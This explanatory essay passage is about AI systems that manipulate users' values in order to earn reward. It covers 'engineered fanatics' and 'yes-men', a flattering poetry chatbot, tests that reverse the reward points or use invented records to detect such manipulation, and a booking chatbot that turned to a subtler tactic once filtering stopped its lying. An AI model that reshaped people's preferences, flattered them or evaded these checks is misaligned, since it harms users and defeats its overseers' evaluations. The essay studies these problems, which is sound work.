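A post on an online AI alignment forum describes an extreme case of this worry, in which an AI can give people almost any values through extreme propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. If the AI's task is to maximize whatever people agree to, it does best by getting them to agree to the goal that is easiest to score highly on. Each person becomes an "engineered fanatic" for that goal and would endorse the process that changed their values.

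The post suggests a way to detect this that doesn't rely on the fanatic's opinion. Suppose the company gives its chatbot 10 points for satisfying a lover of free verse and 5 for satisfying a lover of rhyme, then trains a second copy with the points reversed. If the chatbot can't change people's taste, reversing the points should make little difference, because each copy can only serve readers according to the taste they already have. If it can, the first copy earns more points by turning readers toward free verse, and the second by turning them toward rhyme. If readers' final taste follows the points, which the company set arbitrarily, it probably didn't change because they learned about poetry.

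However, the AI might turn people into "yes-men" who agree to anything it suggests. Yes-men are useful whichever goal earns more points, so both copies would produce them and the comparison would show no difference. The yes-men would also endorse the way they had been changed.

A company could test whether its users would approve of any method the chatbot used to teach them. It could show half of them the true record of their lessons and the other half an invented record in which the chatbot lied throughout, then tell the second group afterward that the record was false. If 95% endorse the true record and 92% endorse the invented one, their approval is almost no evidence about the method. If the figures are 95% and 20%, users are at least distinguishing between methods, though a subtler chatbot might still have taught them to condemn lying and approve of everything it actually does.

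### Standards the system cannot reach

One reply to the objection is that people can settle the standard before the system influences them. The flatterer could not have shaped what Owen wrote down before his first lesson. A developer can also commit itself in writing. Anthropic's constitution limits Claude to "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments. Under the constitution, a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable only if the user would "endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. An evaluator could check a conversation against that text, whatever the user now thinks.

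This keeps one chatbot from setting the standards it is judged by, but other things shaped Owen's early standards, perhaps including other chatbots. Someone also has to decide what "legitimate" and "on reflection" mean in a given case. Standards sometimes ought to change, too. Anthropic expects to revise its document, and Owen may learn something about teaching that gives him good reason to revise his standards. The company must then either accept his revisions, which the flattering chatbot can influence, or hold him to what he thought as a beginner.

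Another reply is to let other people judge. Readers who have never used either chatbot could examine the lessons without knowing how anyone's taste changed. The flattering chatbot has never praised them, so they have no reason to be loyal to it. But they will disagree with each other about some lessons, which limits how well any proxy can match their judgments. They also wouldn't notice that the chatbot had picked dull rhymed poems unless the company showed them what it had to choose from. Some may know too little about poetry, and a reader who has never enjoyed free verse might mistake Rosa's lessons for indoctrination. And once nearly everyone uses a system, few people who haven't used it will be left to judge.

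The most modest reply is that a test only needs to rule out clear cases. A company can reject invented praise or a rigged selection of poems without a full theory of legitimate change, and people who disagree about much else can agree on rejecting them.

Many real cases are less clear. A video site might show someone jazz for weeks until she loves it. She never went looking for jazz, and the site profits from her viewing, but nobody lied to her and she could have stopped at any time. A rule against clear manipulation would allow this.

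Such a rule may also push systems toward the unclear cases. After filtering stopped Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot from lying, it used a subtler tactic instead. If the company banned false praise, the flatterer could learn to give Owen deserved praise, but only when he chose free verse.
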